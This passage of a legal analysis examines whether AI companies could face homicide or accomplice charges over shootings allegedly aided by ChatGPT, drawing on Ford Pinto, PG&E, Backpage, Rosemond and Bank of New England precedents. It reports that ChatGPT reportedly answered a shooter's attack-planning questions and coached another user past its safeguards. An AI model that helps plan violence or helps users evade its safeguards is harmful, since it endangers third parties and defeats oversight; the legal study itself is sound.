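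A company can also have warnings on file without anyone there taking them as a sign of serious danger. Denny Gioia ran Ford's recall office in the early 1970s. In *Penn State's Denny Gioia and The Homicide Prosecution Of Ford Motor Company*, he told Corporate Crime Reporter that he was used to getting 25 to 50 reports before recommending a recall, and that his file on Pinto fires "never got big." He thinks both Ford's prosecution and its acquittal were justified.

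### The decision not to charge Uber

In March 2018 a self-driving car Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the automated braking system had been off, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior," according to Fortune (2019). Uber relied on the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Phoenix New Times reported that Vasquez was looking down just before the crash and that her phone had been streaming a television show.

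Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighboring Yavapai County, took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In March 2019 she wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

Just Security takes Polk's decision as a sign that the makers of autonomous technology are hard to convict unless they clearly foresaw the harm or disregarded a known risk. That may be right, but Polk gave no reasons, as Jones Day (2019) points out, and Uber's reliance on a backup driver may have mattered more. An engineer who knew that the automatic braking was off might honestly have believed that the driver would brake, which makes conscious disregard harder to prove. But people are bad at watching a machine that they almost never have to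 correct, so a prosecutor could have argued that the belief was grossly careless.

### The guilty pleas

BP's eleven manslaughter counts came from an old federal statute about deaths on ships, often called seaman's manslaughter. Federal courts have generally held that ordinary negligence is enough for a conviction under it. BP's guilty plea rested on the conduct of its two supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon. The company admitted that they had seen clear signs that the well was not secure and had failed to take obvious steps to prevent the blowout. In 2015, more than two years after the plea, a federal appeals court held that the statute did not apply to supervisors in their kind of job, so neither man could be convicted under it.

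Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, pleaded guilty in June 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter for the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise in November 2018. The fire started when a worn hook failed on one of its transmission towers. KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire* summarizes the evidence that prosecutors presented to a grand jury:

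- In 2007 an engineer asked for $800,000 to replace part of the line, writing that "the probability of that failure is imminent." PG&E set aside $200,000, then cancelled the work in 2009 over the project manager's objections.
- In 2012 a tower on the line collapsed and dragged down four others. An engineer recommended inspecting the remaining towers, but PG&E did not do it.
- PG&E sent untrained staff to inspect the line, and they did so hastily.

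PG&E was also on probation at the time, after a federal conviction over a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people. Mike Ramsey, the district attorney who brought the case, told CapRadio that a pattern of negligence can eventually amount to gross negligence. KPBS reported that he left one other death out of the case because he could not prove that the utility had caused it.

PG&E was convicted of 84 killings. Prosecutors also considered charging individual employees but decided they lacked the evidence. Because the company pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether it could be convicted without proof that any individual employee was guilty.

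### What separated the pleas from the acquittal and the refusal

PG&E and BP pleaded guilty to charges that required only negligence, whereas Cosentino had to prove that Ford was reckless. The warnings at PG&E and BP were also more directly connected to the disasters. The PG&E engineer was writing about the same transmission line, and BP's supervisors saw the signs on the night of the blowout. The jury in Indiana never saw Ford's tests of earlier Pintos. It may also have mattered that someone outside the company hit the Pinto, and that Uber had a driver whose job was to brake. After a mass shooting, an AI company could make a much stronger argument that someone else was responsible, because the shooter committed a deliberate crime.

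The companies also had different incentives to go to trial. Ford faced nearly 40 civil suits over the Pinto, and its executives feared that a conviction would expose it to huge punitive damages. It reportedly set aside $1 million to defend itself against a possible $30,000 fine. PG&E had already negotiated $25.5 billion in settlements and was trying to get out of bankruptcy, so paying a $3.5 million fine to end the case added little to its costs. OpenAI's position is more like Ford's, since it has dozens of civil suits pending. The two pleas are therefore weak evidence of what a jury would do if OpenAI went to trial.

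### When repeated warnings prove conscious disregard

A case about a fatal dog attack shows how warnings can prove recklessness. In 2001, two large dogs belonging to Marjorie Knoller and her husband killed a neighbor in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. People had told Knoller that the dogs had killed livestock, and had advised her to muzzle and train them. The dogs had gotten out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. Knoller admitted that she wasn't strong enough to control them, but she kept walking them through the building unmuzzled, according to Just Security. A jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter and second-degree murder.

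In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that this kind of murder, which does not require an intent to kill, requires "awareness of engaging in conduct that endangers the life of another." The trial judge had set a stricter standard, knowledge of a high probability of death, while the appeals court had thought it enough to disregard a risk of serious injury. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court, which upheld the murder verdict. Just Security incorrectly describes the Supreme Court as having found the evidence sufficient.

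The warnings were powerful evidence because they all reached one person and were all about the same two dogs. After 30 incidents, it is hard to believe that Knoller didn't understand the danger. Thirty complaints about 30 different chatbot users, each read by a different employee, would be much less persuasive. Just Security suggests that a developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings that its model was helping with specific, imminent and serious harm, and chose not to use feasible safeguards widely recognized in the industry. The medicine chatbot case would be close to Knoller's if the one manager who could switch the feature off received repeated reports of the same drug mix-up.

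Knoller was convicted of murder, so manslaughter is not necessarily the most serious charge available. But prosecutors who seek a murder conviction have to be careful about combining that charge with lesser ones. In 1985, an Illinois judge found three executives of Film Recovery Systems guilty of murder after a worker died of cyanide poisoning, and found the company guilty of involuntary manslaughter. An appellate court reversed the convictions in 1990, reasoning that the same evidence could not show both that the defendants knew death was strongly probable and that they had merely been reckless.

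### Not calling the police

Much of the criticism of OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge is that it did not call the police. Even if someone at the company foresaw the deaths, that omission could be homicide only if the law required the company to act.

In *Jones v. United States* (1962), a federal appeals court reversed a woman's manslaughter conviction over a baby who had died of neglect in her home. The trial judge had not told the jurors that, to convict her, they had to find she had a legal duty to care for the child. The court listed four sources of such a duty: a statute, a close relationship such as parent and child, a contract, and voluntarily taking over the care of a helpless person in a way that keeps others from helping. Many courts also impose a duty on people who created the danger.

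Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. They have no similar general duty to report a user who seems likely to kill someone. The Stored Communications Act allows the services it covers to tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death, but does not require them to.

A contract can create a duty to act. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer can be guilty of manslaughter because the lifeguard agreed to protect swimmers. A chatbot company's contract is with the user, not the user's potential victims, and a statement that the company *may* report threats is not a promise to report them.

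*Creating the danger.* In *People v. Oliver* (1989), the defendant took a very drunk man home from a bar and let him inject heroin in her bathroom. He collapsed, and she went back to the bar. A California appeals court upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter, partly because she had taken him away from a public place where others might have helped him. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that a company whose chatbot helped a user plan an attack had made the danger worse and so had a duty to act. But Oliver knew about the heroin and saw the man collapse, so the argument is much weaker if nobody at the company had read the conversation. It is also weaker if the user already had the plan and the chatbot added little.

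*Voluntary undertaking.* OpenAI scans conversations, employs reviewers and sometimes contacts the police. One could argue that it has therefore taken on protecting the public and must do it properly. But courts usually want evidence that the victims relied on the help or that it left them worse off. The people of Tumbler Ridge did not know that OpenAI had reviewed the account, so they could not have relied on it. The argument would be stronger if another organization had decided not to warn the police because it thought OpenAI would.

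People in this debate mention *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* more often than any other case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff, a student, after telling a university psychologist that he intended to kill her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists who determine, or should determine, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person.

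*Tarasoff* does not settle whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police. It was a civil lawsuit, and the duty came from the special relationship between a therapist and a patient. A chatbot company has no such relationship with most of its users, even if some of them treat the chatbot as a therapist. California law now also focuses on threats against reasonably identifiable victims, but a user may threaten a place or nobody in particular. A Florida appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991. Florida has since required psychiatrists to report certain specific threats to the police, but the law does not mention software companies.

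*Tarasoff* could still matter indirectly. The Model Penal Code accepts a duty "otherwise imposed by law," and many lawyers think this includes civil law duties. If a court in one of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits ruled that OpenAI had a duty to protect the victims, prosecutors in later cases would try to rely on that ruling. They would have more trouble using it to prosecute over Tumbler Ridge itself, because the Constitution requires fair warning of what is criminal and the omission came before the ruling.

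### Releasing the product and keeping it available

Prosecutors can avoid the question of duty by charging the company with an act rather than an omission. PG&E, for example, kept sending electricity through a line that its engineers had warned about. An AI company also acts when it releases a model, removes a safeguard, or keeps a feature running after a bad test result.

Prosecutors must show that the company had the required mental state when it committed the act they charge, which may be difficult. Releasing a chatbot is a clear act, but at that point the company may know only that a few users will be violent, not who they are or what they will do, and it can argue that the benefits to everyone else justify the risk. Once a reviewer reads one user's threats, the company has far more specific information, but people then usually blame it for failing to call the police, and a failure to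 act can be criminal only if there was a legal duty to act.

They would have both if a company kept serving a particular user after its staff recognized that the user was dangerous. The public record does not show this in either shooting. A record showing that an employee recognized the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account before the attack and left it open would change that. Test results showing that ChatGPT repeatedly helped users plan attacks, along with a decision to release it anyway, would also change that, though in a different way.

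## Charging the company as an accomplice to the user's crime

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, has proposed treating OpenAI as a party to the murders at Florida State University, rather than charging it with a homicide of its own. Under this theory, the state wouldn't have to prove that the company killed anyone, but it would have to prove that the company meant to help the person who did, which is usually harder than proving recklessness.

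### What Florida's statute requires

Under Florida Statutes' *Principal in first degree* (2024), anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime is a principal to it if someone commits or attempts it. A principal faces the same punishment as the perpetrator and need not have been present at the scene.

The statute does not mention a mental state, but Florida's courts require one. The Florida First District Court of Appeal's *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes v. State of Florida* (2013) reproduces the standard jury instruction, which has two parts:

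1. The defendant "had a conscious intent that the criminal act be done."
2. The defendant did or said something that was meant to "incite, cause, encourage, assist or advise" the perpetrator, and that actually did so.

Prosecutors lose if they can prove only one of these. In *Scott Ammons v. State of Florida* (2018), Chief Judge Thomas found enough evidence that the defendant had intended to take part in a methamphetamine deal, but reversed the conviction because nobody had shown that he did anything to help. The Florida District Court of Appeal's *S.G. v. State* (1991) concerned a boy who hit a schoolmate in the face. Other boys joined in, and one of them took the victim's jewelry. The punch plainly helped the thief, but the court threw out the robbery finding because nothing showed that the boy had intended a robbery. (It applied a strict rule about circumstantial evidence that Florida's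 Supreme Court abandoned in 2020, so a similar case might come out differently now.)

Florida's leading case gives prosecutors more support. Susan Staten was present while her companions planned to rob a drug dealer, waited in the car while they robbed and shot him, and then drove them away. In *Staten v. State*, Barkett (1988) agreed that "mere knowledge" of a crime is not participation in it, but upheld her murder conviction. The opinion also cites with approval a rule that prosecutors can prove an accomplice's intent by showing that she knew what the perpetrator intended. Read literally, that rule would almost eliminate the difference between knowing and intending. The facts of Staten's case suggest a narrower reading, in which knowing the plan is strong evidence of intent for someone who has already joined it. A company that offers the same service to everyone would argue that it never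 joined the user's plan.

### Whose intent would count?

When Uthmeier announced the investigation, he said that if a person had given Phoenix Ikner the same answers, prosecutors would charge that person as "a principal in first-degree murder." Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that he also acknowledged the state was in "uncharted territory."

He may well be right about the imaginary person. Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that, according to the logs, Ikner spent the hours before the attack asking when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. A student writing a paper could ask any one of these questions, but a person who answered all of them for one man on one day would have trouble persuading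 a jury that they suspected nothing. Prosecutors could charge this person with much less evidence than they would need for a conviction, which would require the jury to find that the person wanted the shooting to happen, or at least knew that Ikner intended it and chose to help.

But the comparison depends on imagining a person in ChatGPT's place. A jury could infer that person's intent from what they must have understood. ChatGPT has no intent that criminal law recognizes, and nothing public suggests that any employee was reading the conversation as it happened. The state may be able to prove that Ikner received help, but it has nobody who both understood what he was planning and meant to help him.

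Criminal law treats an unwitting courier who delivers poison as a tool, and whoever used the courier is as guilty as if they had delivered it themselves. The rule applies only if the person using the tool wants the crime to happen, and nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting at Florida State.

It is easier to attribute a chatbot's words to the company than to show that the company had criminal intent. Just Security describes a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. But that was a civil claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires no intent. Even if a Florida court accepted that ChatGPT's answers were OpenAI's acts, prosecutors would still have to prove intent separately.

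One possible response is to redefine intent in criminal law. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, argues that existing law cannot reach a chatbot, because software "cannot 'want' to help," but that perhaps the law should. Sheppard, a criminal defense specialist who has represented a mass shooter, suggests prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has full information about a highly foreseeable crime and generates answers that unequivocally aid it. She leaves open whom to punish. Her test would also make it hard to distinguish a company that wanted to help criminals from one whose safeguards failed once, a distinction that accomplice law exists largely to make.

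By September, Perry reports, Uthmeier wanted to know what corporate executives had intended and how much they had known about the crimes. These are better questions, but awareness alone may not be enough for the charge he has in mind. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, write that a developer can be criminally liable if it meant to help someone break the law, realized that criminals would probably use its product, or saw obvious dangers and disregarded them. That is a reasonable description of criminal law in general, but it understates what Florida must prove to make OpenAI a principal to murder. Consciously ignoring a risk can support a manslaughter charge, but a jury could find that OpenAI did so and still doubt that anyone there had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done."

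### Why American courts usually demand purpose

The main federal criminal case on accomplice liability, *Rosemond v. United States* (Kagan, 2014), arose from a marijuana deal. The buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and someone in the selling group fired at him. Prosecutors could not be sure that Justus Rosemond was the shooter, so they argued that he had either fired the gun or aided and abetted its use. Kagan wrote that an accomplice must take an affirmative act to further the crime and must intend to facilitate it. She quoted Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that an accomplice takes part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about."

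The act of helping can be very small. Helping with any part of a crime counts as helping with the whole, so OpenAI would gain little on this point by showing that Ikner could have found the same facts elsewhere. The ordinariness of the facts matters more to intent, since people routinely share ordinary facts without wanting anyone to commit a crime.

Kagan then loosened the intent requirement. A person who actively participates in a crime, knowing its extent and character, intends it, even if they would have preferred a different crime or no gun. But they have to know early enough to walk away. The trial judge had not told Rosemond's jury this, so the Supreme Court set aside the judgment. A chatbot company is much less like Rosemond than like the gun store owner Kagan mentioned in a footnote, who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used." The Court declined to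 say whether that owner would be an accomplice.

Two later decisions are more favorable to companies, but both came from civil lawsuits. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The statute they sued under covers anyone who *knowingly* provides substantial assistance, which sounds easier to prove than purpose. The Court still ruled unanimously for the companies, because they had only provided a generally available service and failed to remove the group from it. Just Security treats the decision as support for a demanding standard in criminal cases too, and that seems right. But the relatives had not alleged that the attackers used the platforms to plan the attack, whereas Florida's complaint is that Ikner used ChatGPT to plan his.

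The other decision was also in a civil case, but it depended on criminal law. Mexico sued seven American gunmakers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most such lawsuits unless the company itself broke a gun law, so Mexico argued that the gunmakers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. Writing for a unanimous Court in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Kagan (2025) rejected the argument. Merchants do not become accomplices just because they know that some customers will misuse what they sell. Failing to prevent a crime seldom counts as aiding it unless the law separately requires the company to act. A claim that a company assists crime in general, rather than a particular crime, requires evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" participation.

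Florida would have one advantage over Mexico, because it can name the accused gunman, the crime and the conversation. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence, which faulted Mexico for not identifying the dealers who had broken the law. But Mexico at least alleged that the gunmakers knew which dealers were breaking the law, whereas Uthmeier has not publicly said that anyone at OpenAI knew about Ikner before the shooting.

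Kagan cited *Direct Sales v. United States*, a 1943 criminal case, as an example of a seller who did go too far. A mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. A typical physician bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a *year*, so this doctor was getting at least 300 times the usual amount of morphine. The pharmacy offered him discounts, pressed him to buy more and carried on after law enforcement warned it. Its knowledge mattered because it was also trying to increase the sales.

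None of these decisions binds a Florida court interpreting Florida's own statute. Still, Florida's jury instruction is close to Hand's formula, and Florida judges would probably find the federal reasoning persuasive.

### Backpage and FedEx

Federal prosecutors have tried to convict people at companies whose customers were criminals, and two of their cases ended very differently. Backpage was a classified advertising website full of thinly disguised ads for prostitution. The government seized it in 2018 and charged seven people involved in running it. Its chief executive and its sales director pleaded guilty. In 2023 a jury convicted three more executives, including co-founder Michael Lacey, who was convicted only of money laundering. The main charge came from the Travel Act, which punishes people who themselves promote or facilitate certain crimes, so this was not strictly accomplice liability,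 but the Act requires a similar intent.

In 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs by delivering pills for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that drug regulators and members of Congress had warned the company repeatedly, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies after learning of arrests and convictions of people who ran them. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, but FedEx went to trial. The government dropped the case four days into the trial. It gave no reason, but Judge Charles Breyer had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.

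Just Security draws three factors from the contrast. They are one guide's reading of a few convictions and an unexplained dismissal. Courts therefore don't have to apply them, but they are a sensible way to think about intent.

Backpage's help was more specific than FedEx's. Backpage's staff edited ads to remove explicit offers of sex for money and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderators, while FedEx delivered packages.

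*Did the help mainly serve criminals?* Advice on disguising a prostitution ad is useful only to someone placing one. FedEx's delivery service was useful to almost everybody, and it gave the pharmacies much the same service as other customers. (The indictment alleged some special treatment. After couriers complained that people were stopping their trucks to demand pills, FedEx began holding some pharmacies' packages at its stations for collection.)

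*Was the business built around the crime?* Backpage tried to win the prostitution market when its main competitor, Craigslist, closed its adult section, whereas the pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's business.

Prosecutors also alleged that Backpage capped the number of reports it sent to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. Florida has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on reporting crimes, and this allegation gives it a reason to want them. A cap that applies regardless of what the ads contain is hard to explain except as a way to protect revenue. But a rule that staff should call the police only about credible and imminent threats has an obvious innocent explanation, since most people who write violent things to a chatbot are not about to hurt anyone.

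### A general chatbot and a single answer

As a business, ChatGPT looks like FedEx on all three factors. It offers the same general service to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom use it lawfully, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's revenue depends on users who commit murder.

A single answer can look much more like Backpage. If a user describes an attack and asks a question about it, the reply may be tailored to that place and plan and useful only to the attacker. Uthmeier had this in mind when he said in a statement that AI "picks the hour, chooses the place, and walks someone through the plan" (MLex, *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says*, 2026). One reply cannot answer the question about the business, and OpenAI keeps its advantage on that question.

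The three factors matter only as evidence of what people intended, so it would be a mistake to conclude that two of them count against OpenAI. When a Backpage employee rewrote an ad, it showed that the employee understood what the advertiser was selling and wanted the ad to run. ChatGPT tailors a reply to a would-be killer by the same process it uses to adjust a recipe. The tailoring shows that the user got real help, but it is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI wanted.

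ChatGPT reportedly coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter on evading safeguards. An employee who did that would be behaving much like Backpage's staff. When software does it, the most likely explanation is that the safeguards failed, and a company does not normally build safeguards hoping they will fail.

Specific answers could become evidence of intent if people at the company made choices about them. If executives learned that ChatGPT was coaching users past its safeguards and kept the behavior because those users were profitable, the case would be much closer to Backpage. A firm that removed the safeguards from a model and advertised it to fraudsters would be closer still.

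### How strong is the case for charging OpenAI?

Sheppard expects OpenAI's developers to rely on *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case about a man who ran a telephone answering service. Lauria knew that some of his customers were prostitutes and said he "tolerated" them as long as they paid. He charged them nothing extra and gave them no special help, and the court held that knowledge of this kind did not make him a party to their crimes.

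But another passage in *Lauria* could help prosecutors. The court suggested that an operator who knew his service was helping to extort a ransom or distribute heroin might be guilty based on knowledge alone, as might someone who sold gasoline knowing that the buyer was making firebombs for terrorists. Mass murder is at least as serious as any of these. A prosecutor could combine this passage with the rule cited in *Staten* and the question that *Rosemond* left open, and argue that anyone who gives specific help to a person they know is about to kill has intended the killing, whatever they hoped would happen. Many people would find that argument convincing, and they should if the helper really knew. But California's view would not bind a Florida court, and prosecutors there would still need to identify someone who knew.

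Prosecutors might try to find the knowledge further back, in the design of the product. If safety tests had shown that ChatGPT would help people plan attacks, and executives released it anyway, the state could say that they chose in advance to provide the help. This runs into Kagan's point about merchants. Knowing that a few unidentified users will commit crimes is different from joining in any one of those crimes, and if it weren't, phone companies and mapmakers would be accomplices to a great many burglaries. Evidence like this fits a reckless homicide charge much better. (In New York and a few other states, prosecutors could also consider a lesser crime, criminal facilitation, which covers people who help while believing that the other person probably intends a crime. Florida has no general offense of this kind.)

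Federal prosecutors have shown little interest in bringing such cases. In an August 2025 speech about digital assets, Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent generally should not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. That view does not bind Florida's prosecutors. OpenAI has made a related argument in asking a federal court to dismiss three civil suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarizes the company's position as being that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. A criminal court wouldn't need to accept that argument to acquit, because on the public record no one at the company knew what Ikner was planning.

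### Continuing to serve a user known to be dangerous

Suppose a reviewer reads a conversation in which a user describes a planned attack, and concludes that the user means it. The account stays open, and the next day the user asks another question about the plan, which the chatbot answers.

The prosecution has a much stronger case here because somebody knew about a specific crime before it happened, when the company could still have withdrawn its help. *Rosemond* requires this kind of advance knowledge. The company also did more than fail to call the police, because its service kept answering the user. And it could no longer argue that a merchant cannot know which customers are dangerous.

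The case would still not be easy. The reviewer may have had no power to close the account, or may have passed the conversation to a manager who thought the user was fantasizing. The company might have left the account open because the police asked it to, or because it feared losing track of him. All of these are reasons to doubt that anyone wanted the attack to succeed, though some reflect much better on the company than others. A prosecutor would have the strongest case if the person who recognized the danger also had the authority to close the account and kept it open for a commercial reason.

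In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the account that its staff had reviewed but did not alert the police. Even if OpenAI should have alerted the police, the ban is evidence that it did not want the user's crime to succeed.

### The law Uthmeier wants

Uthmeier's investigation had grown to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida by the time he called for new criminal penalties in September. The main suspect in that case had also used ChatGPT. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that his proposed law would apply to the owners and distributors of an AI product that takes part in a crime, and to any company that controls the product. Companies with "practical control" over matters such as training and safety settings could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor or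 a suspension of their business in Florida.

Nobody had yet drafted the bill, and the public descriptions do not mention what anyone at the company would have to know or intend. If the final version required no intent, prosecutors would no longer need to find someone at OpenAI who had the intent required of an accomplice. Defense lawyers would cite the proposal as an admission that existing law doesn't cover the company, although legislatures sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt. Lawmakers are unlikely to consider the bill before their next regular session begins in March 2027. Because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, the new law could not apply to the shooting at Florida State.

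## Attributing employees' knowledge to the company

When American prosecutors can't identify one employee who is guilty of the whole crime, they sometimes try to attribute the combined knowledge of several employees to the company. Courts have been fairly willing to combine employees' knowledge but much less willing to combine their intent. Nearly all the criminal cases are about breaches of regulations rather than deaths.

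### One guilty employee

The Supreme Court approved respondeat superior for a federal crime in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909). Managers at the railroad had paid illegal rebates to a sugar shipper, and the railroad argued that a corporation could not be guilty of a crime. The Court disagreed, relying on a legal treatise's reasoning that if a corporation can "level mountains, fill up valleys, lay down iron tracks," it can also intend to do so (quoted in Crudo and Schalkwyk, *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind*, 2017). The Court was discussing crimes that consist of purposely doing something prohibited, and it added that a corporation cannot commit some crimes. Later federal courts have paid little attention to either qualification.

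Under the modern rule, a company is liable for an employee's crime only if the employee committed it while doing their job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee's rank does not matter, and the company is usually liable even if it had forbidden the conduct. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction because a purchasing agent had threatened to withdraw the hotel's business from a supplier, even though his manager had told him not to.

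The requirement of a benefit is also easy to meet. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) describes the case of Sun-Diamond, a company whose lobbyist defrauded it to make illegal payments to help a friend. The appeals court thought the company looked more like a victim than a perpetrator, but upheld the charges because the lobbyist might also have meant to help his employer.

Prosecutors still face the difficulty that one person must satisfy every element of the crime. For example, a moderator may be sure that a user is about to kill someone but lack the power to close the account, while the manager who has that power may never have heard of the user.

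### High managerial agents

Many states use a narrower rule from the Model Penal Code. For most serious crimes, including homicide, a company is guilty under the Code only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorized, requested, commanded, carried out or recklessly tolerated the offense. A high managerial agent is an officer, or anyone else with enough responsibility that one can fairly assume their conduct represents company policy. (The Code has a broader rule for minor offenses and for some crimes defined elsewhere, where any employee will do. It also has a separate rule for a company that fails to perform a specific duty that the law imposes on corporations.)

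Homicide is mostly a state crime. Federal homicide law covers only special places and situations, such as the deaths at sea for which BP pleaded guilty. A manslaughter charge against an AI company will therefore usually fall under a state's rule for attributing knowledge, and federal decisions about banks and pipelines that favor prosecutors may not help much.

Suppose a junior engineer removes a safeguard from a chatbot, realizing that someone could die as a result, and someone does. Under the federal rule, the engineer's recklessness could be enough to convict the company. Under the Code, prosecutors would have to show that someone senior took part, or knew the engineer was probably doing this and let it happen. A warning that never got past middle management would be poor evidence of either.

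States also disagree about who is senior enough. New York's version includes people who supervise subordinates in a managerial capacity, which might cover the head of a moderation team. Under the Code's own definition, the executive who writes the policy on calling the police would probably qualify, but a reviewer who applies it probably would not. The organization charts that Florida demanded from OpenAI would help determine who qualifies. But Florida has no statute modeled on this part of the Code, and its courts have decided few cases on the subject.

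### Bank of New England

The best-known case on collective knowledge is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government within fifteen days, and willfully failing to do so was a crime. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a regular customer named James McDonough handed a teller at the bank's Prudential branch two to four checks at once. Each check was for less than $10,000, but together they always totaled more, and the teller gave him all the cash in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

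To prove willfulness, prosecutors had to show that the bank knew about the reporting requirement and that it intended to break the law. The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find each.

- *Knowledge.* The bank knew of the requirement if any one employee had learned of it in the course of their job. Alternatively, the jury could add employees' knowledge together. If employee A knew one part of the requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all."
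- *Intent.* The bank acted willfully if an employee willfully failed to file a report. It also acted willfully if its failure to file came from "flagrant organizational indifference." On this point the judge told jurors to consider how the bank had trained its staff, checked their work, responded to information and followed its own policies.

The bank objected that the jury instruction would allow a conviction for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit disagreed, calling the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide up both their operations and the knowledge of them.

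The employees' knowledge in this case was unusually easy for the jury to combine. A teller might know that the bank has to report withdrawals over $10,000, and an auditor might know that several checks can count as one withdrawal. Together, those two facts make up the rule. Evidence that a product is dangerous is harder to combine, because somebody has to judge how much weight each piece deserves.

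The jury may not have needed to combine different employees' knowledge. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once decided not to report him because he was "a good customer." If Wong was right, Murphy alone had both the knowledge and the intent. Covington infers that the appeals court was relying on respondeat superior, despite its long discussion of collective knowledge.

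This reading has much in its favor, but two facts fit it badly. Wong described Murphy's decision on one occasion, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. The jury also acquitted Murphy and another head teller of aiding and abetting the bank's failures. The First Circuit also pointed to broader evidence. Staff thought McDonough was a bookie and suspected him of trying to avoid the reports, and a memo had told every branch manager and head teller to report multiple transactions that exceeded $10,000 in a day. The judges held that a jury could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether they should report him. The jury may therefore have based most of the convictions on the bank's general attitude, but its reasoning is unknown.

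Other courts might have overturned the conviction because the jury had acquitted the tellers. Diamantis mentions a 1949 decision in which a different appeals court reversed a dairy company's antitrust conviction because all the individual defendants had been acquitted.

The bank's later behavior also counted against it. On August 7, 1984, it learned that law enforcement was investigating McDonough, and the branch manager and head teller were told that his withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report his last withdrawal, on July 31, but did not. The appeals court allowed the jury to treat this failure as evidence of the bank's attitude all along. A prosecutor could make a similar argument about an AI company that learned after a death how a user had got around its safeguards and did nothing to fix them.

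### The trucking company

*United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.*, decided by the District Court for the Western District of Virginia in 1974, is less famous but closer to the problem of scattered safety warnings. Federal regulations prohibited trucking companies from letting drivers work when they were too ill to drive safely. Absences at T.I.M.E.-D.C.'s terminal in Winchester, Virginia, were costing the company money, so it began sending "unexcused absence" letters to drivers who called in sick. The company said a doctor's note would cancel the letter, but it explained this policy only by word of mouth, and drivers disputed whether they had heard about the notes.

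In September 1972, the wife of a driver named Loring Nail phoned the dispatcher to say that he had hurt his back. Nail learned about the letter, called back to ask for his shift and drove to Baltimore. Six weeks later, the wife of another driver, Carlton Brown, told the same dispatcher that he had an ear infection. Brown also called back and asked to work. He drove 110 miles, vomited and ended up in an emergency room.

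Judge Dalton, who decided the case without a jury, acquitted the company over Nail but convicted it over Brown and fined it $100. The verdicts differed because the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters shortly before Brown's trip. The dispatcher knew that Brown had been ill, and the company knew from the grievance that the letters were worrying its drivers. Together, these facts made it unreasonable to treat Brown's request to work as a sign that he had recovered.

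At an AI company, research findings could serve the same role as the union grievance. Suppose a reviewer dismisses a disturbing conversation because the user claims to be writing a novel, but researchers in another department have found that people planning real violence often make the same claim. A court that followed Dalton could hold that the company knew the claim offered little reassurance.

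But Dalton also wrote that a company knows of a violation if it had the means to detect it, which is constructive knowledge. If courts applied this standard to a chatbot company that stores everything its users type, the company would be treated as knowing almost everything they had told it. A judge might accept that for a $100 fine under a safety regulation, but it can't be right for a homicide charge that requires someone to have been aware of the danger.

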